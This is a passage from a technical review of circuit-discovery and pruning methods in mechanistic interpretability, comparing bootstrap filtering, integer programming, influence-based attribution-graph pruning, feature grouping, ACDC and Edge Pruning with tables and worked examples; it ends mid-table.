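| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.255 | 2.620 | 0.0254 | 0.2849 | 0.1572 |
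| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.441 | 5.609 | 0.0564 | 0.0350 | 0.0336 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 1.242 | 1.255 | 0.1403 | 0.3260 | 0.1404 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 1.822 | 1.914 | 0.1234 | 0.0906 | 0.0586 |
| Gemma-2, ARC (easy) | 1.922 | 1.985 | 0.0417 | 0.0489 | 0.0489 |

CPR rose in all six pairs, plausibly because an edge with an unreliable sign may really be harmful, and the filter removes it before it takes up part of the budget. But CMD got worse in four pairs, and for Qwen-2.5 on IOI it was eleven times as high as before.

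Nikankin and colleagues don't explain this, but the large circuits are probably the cause. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the size axis, so they could produce a CMD of 0.28 by themselves only if their faithfulness were off by almost 3 on average. The large circuits were probably too weak rather than too strong, because adding PNR, which favours helpful edges, brought CMD back down in all three of the worst cases.

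A filter that drops edges whose interval includes zero could limit faithfulness by removing many weak edges that matter together. Suppose a model's edges have a total effect of 10, with 7 from a few reliable edges and 3 from 1,000 edges with a mean score of 0.003 each. If each of the 1,000 has a standard deviation of 0.005 across ten resamples, the interval for its mean runs from −0.0001 to 0.0061. The filter therefore drops all 1,000, and no circuit can reach a faithfulness above 0.7, however many of the remaining edges it includes. Yet if the errors are independent, the combined effect of the dropped edges is known quite precisely, at 3 give or take about 0.2.

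CPR is less sensitive to such losses because the reliable positive edges can raise faithfulness far above 1 without the weak ones. CMD requires faithfulness to settle at 1, and unfiltered circuits approach 1 as they grow because they eventually contain the whole model.

Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent edges and mixing positive edges with strong ones may act as regularisation and make a circuit behave more like the whole model. The results for the filter alone fit this explanation in only two of the six model-task pairs, Gemma-2 on IOI and on MCQA. It's unclear why Gemma-2 differs from the other models on these tasks. On MCQA, the filter and PNR together reduced Gemma-2's CMD from 0.1234 to 0.0586, the largest improvement in the table.

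### How wide the interval should be

The interval in the filter's formula is too narrow if it is meant to measure sampling error. Dividing by $\sqrt{\tau}$ is correct for an average of $\tau$ independent measurements, but the resampled datasets all come from the same $N$ examples, so drawing more of them gives no new information about the model. The standard deviation $\sigma_e$ already estimates how far the score might move with a different set of $N$ examples. $\sigma_e/\sqrt{\tau}$ instead measures how precisely $\tau$ resamples determine the average over all possible resamples.

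An interval based on $\sigma_e$ itself runs from −0.68 to 1.68 for the edge with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the edge's sign is uncertain and the filter should drop it. With ten resamples, the published interval is about three times too narrow. If the threshold is zero and the errors are roughly normal, an edge with no true effect passes this filter more than half the time, instead of the 5% that a 95% interval implies. With enough resamples, almost every edge would pass.

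The filter still removes the edges with the weakest evidence, but it doesn't establish the sign of the remaining edges with 95% confidence. A correct interval would remove more edges, and if losing weak edges worsened CMD, it would probably worsen CMD further.

The number of resamples also affects the CPR results. Nikankin and colleagues tried 5, 10 and 15, and the filter beat unfiltered greedy selection in all six pairs only at 10. For Qwen-2.5 on MCQA, CPR was 1.39 with 5 resamples, 1.25 with 10 and 1.08 with 15, against 1.24 without the filter. A filter that gets looser with more resamples should bring CPR back towards 1.24, not below it, so some of this variation is probably noise. MIB has only 110 training questions and 50 validation questions for MCQA, according to Arad and colleagues. The IOI gains are more convincing because they appear for all three models at every number of resamples.

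Even a correct interval would miss errors that are the same in every resample. An example is the IOI head that ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* identifies it as head 11 in layer 4, and its attribution score is 4.4 times too small. If the cause is the curvature of the loss and not the choice of sentences, resampling would give a stable score that is still far too low. The paper's separate reliability score for such errors is 1.32 for this head, well above the cut-off of 0.3. The paper's correction for curvature moves the head up to 12th, which brings it into the top 20.

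### The ratio in the integer program

In the ILP, PNR is a constraint requiring at least $\text{PNR} \cdot k$ of the selected edges to have positive scores. A higher ratio can only rule out more circuits. If 50% of the edges in the best unconstrained circuit are positive, every ratio up to 0.5 leaves that circuit in place, and higher ratios may force a different one. The results of the plain ILP should therefore appear at low ratios. The validation CMD values that Nikankin and colleagues report show the reverse:

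| Model and task | Plain ILP | PNR 0.3–0.45 | PNR 0.5–0.55 | PNR 0.6–0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0370 | 0.0416 | 0.0416 | 0.0370 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0242 | 0.0322 | 0.0322 | 0.0242 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0646 | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0646 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.1348 | 0.1852 | 0.1852 | 0.1348 |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | 0.1253 | 0.1047 | 0.1068 | 0.1253 |
| Gemma-2, ARC (easy) | 0.0477 | 0.0477 | 0.0477 | 0.0477 |

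If the plain ILP's circuits satisfy a ratio of 0.9, they also satisfy a ratio of 0.3, so the results at 0.3 should be the same. Several circuits could tie for the highest total score, but ties are unlikely to produce the same pattern in five pairs.

The solver may have received a different constraint from the one in the paper. A maximum share of positive edges, for example, would make the plain results appear at high ratios. But under that constraint, ratios of 0.3 and 0.55 should usually give different circuits, whereas in most pairs their CMDs are identical to four decimal places. The code released by Nikankin and colleagues should show which constraint the solver received. Until someone resolves this, we can't use these numbers to tell what a minimum share of positive edges does in the ILP.

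### Results on the public test data

For the test data, Nikankin and colleagues chose one combination for each measure, the ILP with PNR for CMD and the ILP with the bootstrap filter for CPR:

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, ILP with PNR | CPR, greedy | CPR, ILP with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0308 | **0.0294** | 2.490 | **2.506** |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0374 | **0.0370** | 2.266 | **2.509** |
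| Gemma-2, IOI | **0.0658** | 0.0760 | **5.616** | 5.452 |
| Qwen-2.5, MCQA | 0.1846 | **0.1820** | 1.061 | **1.093** |
| Gemma-2, MCQA | **0.0880** | 0.0907 | 1.877 | **1.915** |
| Gemma-2, ARC (easy) | 0.0458 | **0.0451** | **1.910** | 1.892 |

Each combination beat greedy selection in four of the six pairs. For CMD, the four improvements are small (0.0026 at most). CMD worsened for Gemma-2 on IOI by more than the four improvements combined, so the average over the six pairs is slightly worse than with greedy selection.

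The CMD results don't support PNR either. In the four pairs where the combination won, its validation score was identical to that of the plain ILP, so the ratio apparently had no effect. In the other two pairs, Gemma-2 on IOI and on MCQA, the ratio improved the validation score, but the combination lost to greedy selection on the test data. PNR with greedy selection, which did very well for GPT-2 small, has no published test result.

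The CPR results are somewhat stronger, mainly because of Qwen-2.5 on IOI, where the gain is about 11%. The filter probably accounts for most of this gain, since the ILP alone had lowered CPR for that pair on the validation data. Gemma-2 on ARC showed a gain on the validation data, from 1.92 to 2.01, but a small loss on the test data.

Arad and colleagues also list a single entry for all three techniques on MIB's private test set. Its CPR is higher than that of the benchmark's own EAP-IG results in seven of nine pairs. Its CMD is lower in three pairs, equal to two decimal places in three, and higher in three. On MCQA with Llama-3.1 8B, CMD is 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. The bootstrap filter similarly worsened results for Qwen-2.5 on the same task, but Arad and colleagues don't specify which technique produced each circuit in the entry.

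## Pruning feature graphs until people can read them

A faithful circuit can still be hard to understand, partly because a node such as an attention head or an MLP may take part in many unrelated behaviours. Knowing that it belongs to a circuit then explains little. Some researchers instead build circuits from features, which are patterns of activity that a second network has learned to detect inside the model. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas.

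Feature circuits have far more nodes than circuits of heads, and a person has to work out what each node means, so selection has to remove much more. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks, Rager and colleagues kept every feature whose estimated effect on the task metric exceeded a node threshold, and every edge between those features whose effect exceeded an edge threshold. Both thresholds have the same weaknesses as a threshold on the edge scores of an ordinary circuit.

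### What an attribution graph contains

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, prune a different kind of graph, the attribution graph, which covers a single prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at once. For the chosen prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features, fix the attention patterns and rescaling steps at their values on that prompt, and add back the transcoder's errors. The resulting replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

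The graph's nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the transcoder's errors and the possible next words. A feature that is active at three tokens counts as three nodes. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. They are therefore exact for the replacement model, whereas EAP scores are estimates, and they require no corrupted prompt.

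But an edge weight measures only the effect on the next node. A strong edge can lead to a feature that has nothing to do with the answer, so ranking edges by weight would fail for the same reason it fails with information flow routes. The graph is also very large, with about a hundred active features per token and millions of edges even for short prompts, according to Ameisen and colleagues.

### Adding up the indirect paths

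Their pruning procedure estimates how much each node affects the output through every possible path:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the weights into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. For each node, add up the strengths of all its paths to the output. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and the sum is the node's influence.
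4. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total.
5. Recalculate influence in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total score.

Listing every path would take far too long, but matrix algebra can do step 3 at once. Let $P$ be a matrix of the shares from step 2, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then $P^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step paths, $P^3$ those of all three-step paths, and so on:

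$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

The sum ends because the graph has no cycles, which limits how long a path can be. The output's row of $B$ lists the influence of every node. If the graph includes several possible next words, the procedure averages their rows, weighting each by the probability the model gives that word. The output nodes must be exempt from step 4 because they have no paths to themselves and would otherwise rank last.

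A hypothetical graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas has four nodes: the token "Dallas", a "Texas" feature, a "say a Texas city" feature and the output "Austin".

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 5 | 1 |
| Texas → say a Texas city | 3 | 0.75 |
| Dallas → say a Texas city | −1 | 0.25 |
| Texas → Austin | 6 | 0.6 |
| say a Texas city → Austin | 2 | 0.2 |
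| Dallas → Austin | 2 | 0.2 |

Adding up the paths by length gives:

| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 51% |
| Texas | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.75 | 90% |
| say a Texas city | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |

"Dallas" supplies only a fifth of the output's direct input, but the other two nodes also get all their input from it, directly or indirectly, so its influence is 1. The smallest set that reaches 80% is "Dallas" and "Texas". (The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published is slightly stricter. It keeps nodes only while the running share is at or below 80%, which here would leave just "Dallas". In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the two versions rarely differ by more than one node.)

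After "say a Texas city" is removed, "Texas" supplies 75% of the remaining input to "Austin", and "Dallas" supplies the other 25%. The edge scores are 0.75 for Texas → Austin, 0.75 for Dallas → Texas and 0.25 for Dallas → Austin. A 98% threshold keeps all three edges, while an 80% threshold would drop Dallas → Austin.

On real prompts, the default thresholds typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

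### What 80% of the influence means

A node's influence is the probability that a random walk backward from the output passes through it, when each step picks an incoming edge with probability equal to that edge's share. The total influence, 1.95 in the example, is the average number of steps in the walk.

A set of nodes with 80% of the total influence doesn't account for 80% of the answer, because the total counts each path once for every node on it. This gives more weight to long paths, much as the ILP's total score favours long routes. Ameisen and colleagues describe the thresholds as only very roughly a percentage of the influence on the output, and say they chose the values by hand.

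Influence predicts the effect of ablating a feature better than two simpler measures do. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. These changes correlated most closely with influence, then with the feature's direct edge to the output, and least with the feature's activity.

Step 1 discards the signs, so influence measures how involved a node is, not whether it helps. The edge from "Dallas" to "say a Texas city" has a negative weight, yet it counts as a quarter of that feature's input. Two paths that cancel each other out would also both add to a node's influence. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but this would hide features that suppress a wrong answer.

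The graph also leaves out what determines where the model attends, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", a small test model continues with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends. Pruning by influence tends to remove such nodes. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the text after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Keeping more nodes would not help, because the missing step was never in the graph.

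### A share of influence or a fixed number of nodes

Keeping a fixed number of nodes controls the size of the graph but not how much it explains. Keeping enough nodes to cover a fixed share of the influence roughly controls how much the graph explains, but lets its size vary. The graph will be small if a few nodes carry most of the influence and large if thousands carry a little each.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, provide a clear example. They apply influence pruning to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates images from text and processes the two in separate streams. Each of their graphs explains the activity of one feature at one step of the image's creation. These are the median sizes for 51 image features and 35 text features:

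| Stage | Nodes, image | Edges, image | Nodes, text | Edges, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| After merging positions | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| After pruning | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

The graphs for text features are smaller before pruning but larger afterward. Mazur and colleagues attribute this to influence being spread more evenly among text features, so it takes more of them to reach 80%.

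They also apply the 80% threshold to each stream separately. Image features dominate the later layers and text features the early ones, so a single ranking could remove an entire part of the model that contributes to the circuit. Error nodes are exempt from pruning, so the graph still shows how much is unexplained, which is a lot for image features. On average, the features that remain supply about 46% of the target's input and errors supply 30%, while pruning removes only about 4%.

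Merging positions makes the graph much smaller before pruning starts, but opposite effects at different positions can cancel in the combined edge, as Haklay and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge this and keep a map of where each feature was active, but the map can't restore an edge that has cancelled out.

The same threshold can also give very different sizes in different models. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these results:

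| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens that are still in the graph. Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by 0.04, while pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. On average, each node removed in the later step lowers completeness about ten times as much as each one removed in the earlier step.

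*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports graphs with about 585 nodes for Gemma-2 2B at the same 70% threshold, though the prompts, models and features differ. Patel and colleagues use single-layer transcoders, so a concept that persists through the model can appear as a new feature in successive layers. Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features in a graph of this kind, and a cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer.

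### Whether the pruned graph stays connected

Influence takes whole paths into account, so a node can't rank highly unless it has strong paths to the output in the original graph. This is an advantage over ranking edges one at a time, but pruning can still remove those paths.

Suppose a token feeds a chain of three features, the last of which feeds ten more features, and each of those ten supplies a tenth of the output's input. There are no other edges. The token and the three features in the chain each have an influence of 1, and the other ten have 0.1 each, for a total of 5. The top four nodes have exactly 80% of the total, so pruning keeps those four and removes all ten features that connected them to the output.

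Such a complete break is probably uncommon, because most features in a real attribution graph also have some direct effect on the output. A feature is more likely to lose its inputs. If hundreds of weak nodes feed an important feature, all of them may fall below the cut-off. Edge pruning can also disconnect a node whose influence is spread over many weak edges. Neither the pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues nor the algorithm in *DifFRACT* checks for a complete path, so a researcher who needs one has to add clean-up pruning.

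Both groups can also build the graph outward from the target instead of computing it in full, which resembles backward greedy selection. Mazur and colleagues expand up to 1,000 features per graph, 50 at a time, and rank the candidates by

$$\sigma(v) = \sum_{u} |A_{v \to u}| \cdot \text{reach}(u)$$

where the sum covers the features $u$ that they have already expanded, and $\text{reach}(u)$ is the influence of $u$ on the target. Unlike ordinary greedy selection, this gives a strong edge little credit if it leads into a feature that barely matters, because $\text{reach}(u)$ is then small. But the ranking still can't see strong edges further back that the search hasn't reached.

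More expansion improves the graph's predictions only slightly. On 30 targets, Mazur and colleagues compared limits of 500 and 1,500 expansions. The higher limit raised the correlation between predicted and real ablation effects from 0.658 to 0.691, but it roughly doubled the size of the pruned graphs, from 317 nodes to 652.

### Pruning each layer separately

A single cut-off may keep many nodes in some layers of a model and almost none in others, the same problem as with the two streams in FLUX.1. This matters most for long prompts. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study benchmark failures in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, including failures on one benchmark whose inputs average more than 12,000 tokens. They explain the difference between the logit of the model's wrong next word and that of a correct alternative. To keep the graph manageable, they use hidden states instead of features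 as nodes, with one node for each token at each layer.

They score each node by its relevance, which they approximate by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a modified gradient of the logit difference and summing the products. They drop nodes whose relevance is below a fixed threshold and edges with negligible relevance.

A fixed threshold can break every path at once by removing a whole layer. Suppose one layer has two nodes with relevance 5 each and the next has 100 nodes with 0.1 each, so both layers total 10. A threshold of 0.5 keeps both nodes in the first layer and removes all 100 in the second.

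One could instead keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80% of the relevance in each layer. That set would contain both nodes in the first layer and 80 in the other. A share per layer makes sense for this kind of score because relevance propagation passes the logit difference backward from layer to layer, so every layer's total should be about the same. (The version that Tan, Zhang and colleagues use doesn't strictly preserve the total.)

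A separate step then has to check the connections, working backward from the output and keeping a node only if it has an edge to a node already in the graph. This removes nodes with no path to the output, but it can reduce a layer's share below 80%. If two nodes hold 50% and 30% of a layer's relevance, and the 30% node feeds only nodes that pruning has removed, the layer is left with 50%. Like backward greedy selection, this step can also leave parentless nodes.

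### Connected graphs can still be unreadable

A graph in which every node lies on a complete path may still be far too large to understand. After pruning, the median graph in *DifFRACT* has about 53 edges per node for an image feature and about 124 for a text feature. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs while searching for examples, and looked at only 50 to 100 nodes in each. Ameisen and colleagues describe pruned graphs with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges as too much to take in at once, and they built an interactive tool for exploring them.

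Stricter pruning helps somewhat. Patel and colleagues get graphs of roughly 40 to 80 nodes with a 40% threshold, but this discards more than half of the influence. Even with 80 nodes, a person has to read examples of the text that activates each feature. They cite an estimate that annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours.

Many of the nodes also have similar roles. In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. Showing these features as one node makes the graph smaller without removing any of them.

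### Grouping features by hand

Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand into what they call supernodes. They look for features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes.

The strength of the edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ is

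$$\frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} P_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

where $P_{ts}$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and $x_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Suppose $T$ has two features. One gets half its input from $S$ and the rest from other groups, while the other gets 10% from $S$ and 90% from the first feature. A simple average would put the edge at 0.3. The formula gives (1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 1.1, or 0.46, because it gives little weight to the feature that mostly repeats what is already in the group.

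To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues reverse the sign of every feature in a supernode and see how the other supernodes and the output change. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the supernode for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, while the supernodes for the approximate size of the sum were mostly unaffected. This is evidence that the model computes the last digit and the approximate size separately, as the graph shows.

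These tests are weaker than they may seem. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one group on the next is almost certain to appear, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the real test is whether the later effects match. They also chose, for each intervention, the range of layers with the largest effect on the output, and they sometimes needed strong interventions. Suppressing the "say _A" group in the "DAG" example had little effect until they multiplied its activity by −5.

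They don't measure whether the groups are good, leaving readers to judge. They also don't measure how well the final diagrams explain the output, because they deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a maths problem.

### Grouping features automatically

Automatic methods differ mainly in how they decide that two features belong together. Patel and colleagues describe a method by Birardi and Paulo that has a language model write prompts related to the original one, then groups features by how they respond to those prompts. ADAG, by Arora and colleagues, builds an attribution profile for each neuron and clusters the profiles.

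Both approaches may have weaknesses. Features that respond to the same probe prompts may have different effects on the answer, and clusters of similar profiles may not match any concept a person would recognise. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their outputs and by their edges, but found that no automatic method could produce all the kinds of groups they needed.

Patel and colleagues instead have a language model, GPT-5 mini, group the features. It first writes a short description of each feature, based on five pieces of text that strongly activate the feature and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or removes groups. Its instructions are to separate features for a concept from features that make the studied model say it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" go into different groups. Processing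 a graph with 40 to 80 nodes costs about 5 cents, and one with 585 nodes costs 60 cents.

They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model saw a description of a group and had to pick out its one member among ten feature descriptions. In the other, it had to pick the five texts, out of ten, that activated features in the group:

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Picking the feature | Picking the texts |
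|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| By language model, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| By language model, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The language model's large advantage in picking the feature comes partly from the test's design. The model groups features by comparing their descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group match. The wrong options also come from features the method left ungrouped, so they are easy to rule out when the method groups nearly everything relevant. The test with texts is fairer because the grouping step doesn't use them directly, and on that test the language model does about as well as people.

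In a more demanding test, Patel and colleagues used 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, for which the graph should contain a group of features for the intermediate state or country. The method found that group for 97 of them. For two others, the pruned graph contained the features but the method failed to group them, and for one, the pruned graph contained no such features. Even a 40% threshold therefore kept the intermediate step in 99 of 100 cases. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely.

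These are simple questions, and the researchers knew in advance what to look for. On arithmetic prompts, the labels were too coarse to show the known mechanism. To test the method where they didn't know the answer, Patel and colleagues ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia prompts and had another language model select ten graphs for human review. They found two of the ten interesting.

### What grouping adds and what it may hide

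Grouping features saves space, and it also helps because a single feature can be too specific to describe a step in the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, so describing a general step of saying "during" would require combining several features. Groups also make experiments more informative, since suppressing one of six similar features may change very little.

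But grouping is another round of selection, and it has no stated threshold. In the comparison above, people grouped about 34 features, while graphs pruned at the same threshold have about 585 nodes. The finished diagram therefore depends at least as much on what the annotator found relevant as on the influence scores.

An automatic method can have the same bias. Patel and colleagues instruct the language model to leave grammatical features out of the groups unless the prompt is about grammar. This makes most graphs easier to read, but if a grammatical feature played an unexpected part in an answer about geography, the annotated graph would probably not show it. The method also ignores each feature's layer, position and edges to other features, so it could group two features with similar descriptions even if one raises the answer's logit and the other lowers it.

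Labels can be wrong even when a group of features is useful. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature as active when a sum ends in 5, based on examples of text that activated it. When they checked it on every two-digit sum, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few tasks allow such a complete check, and the researchers expect similar mistakes to be harder to detect in areas such as refusing harmful requests, where dozens of features may differ only slightly in meaning.

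## Testing or learning the selection after scoring

Most of the rules described so far select from fixed scores without running the model again, so they can't detect effects that appear only when several edges change together. The backup name movers produce such effects, which may be one reason the integer program's higher total scores didn't lead to higher faithfulness.

Some methods test each edge inside a partly pruned circuit, and others learn which edges to keep by considering all of them together. Both approaches take far more compute than sorting a list of scores, so researchers often combine them with attribution scores.

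### Two edges that each score zero

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show the problem in a toy model. Two attention heads each send a value to the same component, which computes its output from their sum $x$. The formula determines what kind of gate the component is:

| Gate | Output | Both edges clean | One corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
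| OR | $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | $\max(0, x - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | $\max(0, x)$ | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Each head sends 1, except that one of them sends 1.5 in the ADDER gate. Corrupted edges send 0.

The OR gate behaves like the earlier example of two edges that both carry "Mary" to the output. Exact patching gives each edge a score of zero, although corrupting both destroys the output. In the AND gate, each edge scores 1, so the scores add up to 2, but removing both edges lowers the output by only 1. The scores add up to the joint effect only in the ADDER gate.

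EAP also gives both OR edges a score of zero, because the output is flat around the clean input of 2. EAP-IG may do better because its estimate of a single edge's effect is wrong. Suppose the two heads' outputs rise together from 0 to 1 over five blends of the corrupted and clean sentences. The gate's input is then 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two values and 0 at the other three, so each edge gets a score of 0.4 in absolute value. This could partly explain why EAP-IG did better on average than exact patching in MIB.

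### Finding the gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues look for such gates in a real model by combining two kinds of patching. Noising, the usual kind, corrupts one edge while the model runs on the clean sentence. Denoising restores the clean value of one edge while the model runs on the corrupted sentence. Under denoising, the output of an OR gate starts at 0 and restoring either edge raises it to 1, so both edges get high scores. In an AND gate, restoring only one edge doesn't change the output.

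Edges can be classified by comparing a circuit built by denoising with one built by noising. An edge that appears only in the denoising circuit counts as an OR edge, one only in the noising circuit as an AND edge, and one in both as an ADDER edge.

They then removed one or two edges into the same node and measured how much of that node's effect on the output remained, in KL divergence. For OR gates on IOI, the effect was 0.28 with both edges, 0.27 with only one, and zero with neither. For AND gates, it fell from 0.50 to 0.04 or less when they removed a single edge. The single-edge results partly follow from how they sorted the edges, since an edge with a large effect would have been in the noising circuit. The drop to zero after removing both OR edges is stronger evidence.

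The OR edges into a node almost always come from heads with the same role. For example, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name take input from several heads that detect that name. AND gates usually combine heads with different roles.

Denoising alone makes a poor selection method, because it misses AND edges and the circuit then fails. Chen and colleagues therefore use both kinds of patching. For EAP, this means adding the gradient on the corrupted sentence $s'$ to the one on the clean sentence $s$:

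$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \left[\nabla_v L(s) + \nabla_v L(s')\right]$$

Apart from a constant factor, this method is EAP-IG with two blends, the clean sentence and the corrupted one. In the toy OR gate, the slopes at the two ends are 0 and 1, so neither edge scores zero any more. The method takes at most about twice the compute of noising alone.

### Testing each edge in the circuit that remains

The automated search of Conmy and colleagues, called ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), measures each edge's effect after removing the edges it has already rejected. It works as follows:

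1. Start with the whole computation graph as the circuit, and sort the nodes so that the output comes first.
2. At each node, go through the incoming edges one at a time.
3. Corrupt the edge, along with every edge removed so far, and run the model.
4. Remove the edge for good if the KL divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, put it back.

If $G$ is the full model and $H$ is the current circuit, the condition for removing edge $e$ is

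$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

A threshold on scores computed once would drop both edges of an OR gate, because removing either edge alone doesn't change the output. ACDC removes the first edge it tests for the same reason, but keeps the second because removing both would destroy the output. The order of the tests determines which edge it keeps. Conmy and colleagues test edges from later layers first, and they report one task on which the order affected the results.

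The backward order also prevents childless nodes. The search tests all of a node's outgoing edges before it reaches the node itself. If none are left, corrupting the incoming edges has no effect, and the search removes them all. Parentless nodes are still possible, because a node can lose its inputs one by one if each removal does less damage than the threshold.

Small losses can also add up, since $\tau$ limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With a threshold of 0.001, removing 30,000 edges could in principle raise the KL divergence by almost 30. The threshold also doesn't fix the circuit's size, so a researcher who wants a particular size has to run the search several times.

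Each run is slow because almost every test needs its own forward pass on the whole dataset. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that a run on GPT-2 small with 200 IOI examples took more than five hours on one GPU, while EAP took 21 seconds.

ACDC also tends to miss components that hurt performance. If the metric is the logit difference, removing a negative name mover looks like an improvement, and Conmy and colleagues never recovered those heads with that metric. KL divergence penalises any departure from the model's output, but ACDC still found the negative heads only at very low thresholds. The results also depended on the type of ablation. On two tiny models built to run known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly with zero ablation but did poorly with corrupted inputs.

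### Learning a mask over all the edges

Bhaskar and colleagues replace the one-by-one tests with training. Their method, Edge Pruning, runs the circuit in the usual way, except that each edge has a mask between 0 (corrupted) and 1 (in the circuit), and values in between blend the two. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to reduce the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's.

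Without further pressure, training would keep every edge. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that depends on the current sparsity $s$, the share of edges left out, and a target $t$:

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

They raise the target sparsity $t$ gradually during training and adjust the two weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to keep pushing sparsity toward it. The final sparsity is usually slightly below the target, so they sometimes set the target above 1, which no circuit can reach. They also found it hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they added a second set of masks, one per node, which lets training remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once.

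A mask of 0.5 is a problem, because an edge must be either in the circuit or out of it. A model with thousands of half-included edges might work well during training and fail once the masks are rounded. To discourage this, the method draws each mask $z$ at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or exactly 1:

$$z = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ 1.2\,\sigma\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha\right) - 0.1\right)\right)$$

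Here $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\log\alpha$ is adjusted for each edge during training. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. About 71% of draws are exactly 1 when $\log\alpha = 3$ and exactly 0 when $\log\alpha = -3$. After training, the method keeps the edges whose mask is above a cut-off such as 0.5.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, using circuits of about 1,100 edges in GPT-2 small. Each cell gives the KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the running time:

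| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 / 18,783 s | 0.88 / 40,759 s | – |
| EAP | 3.47 / 21 s | 3.66 / 43 s | 3.78 / 12,260 s |
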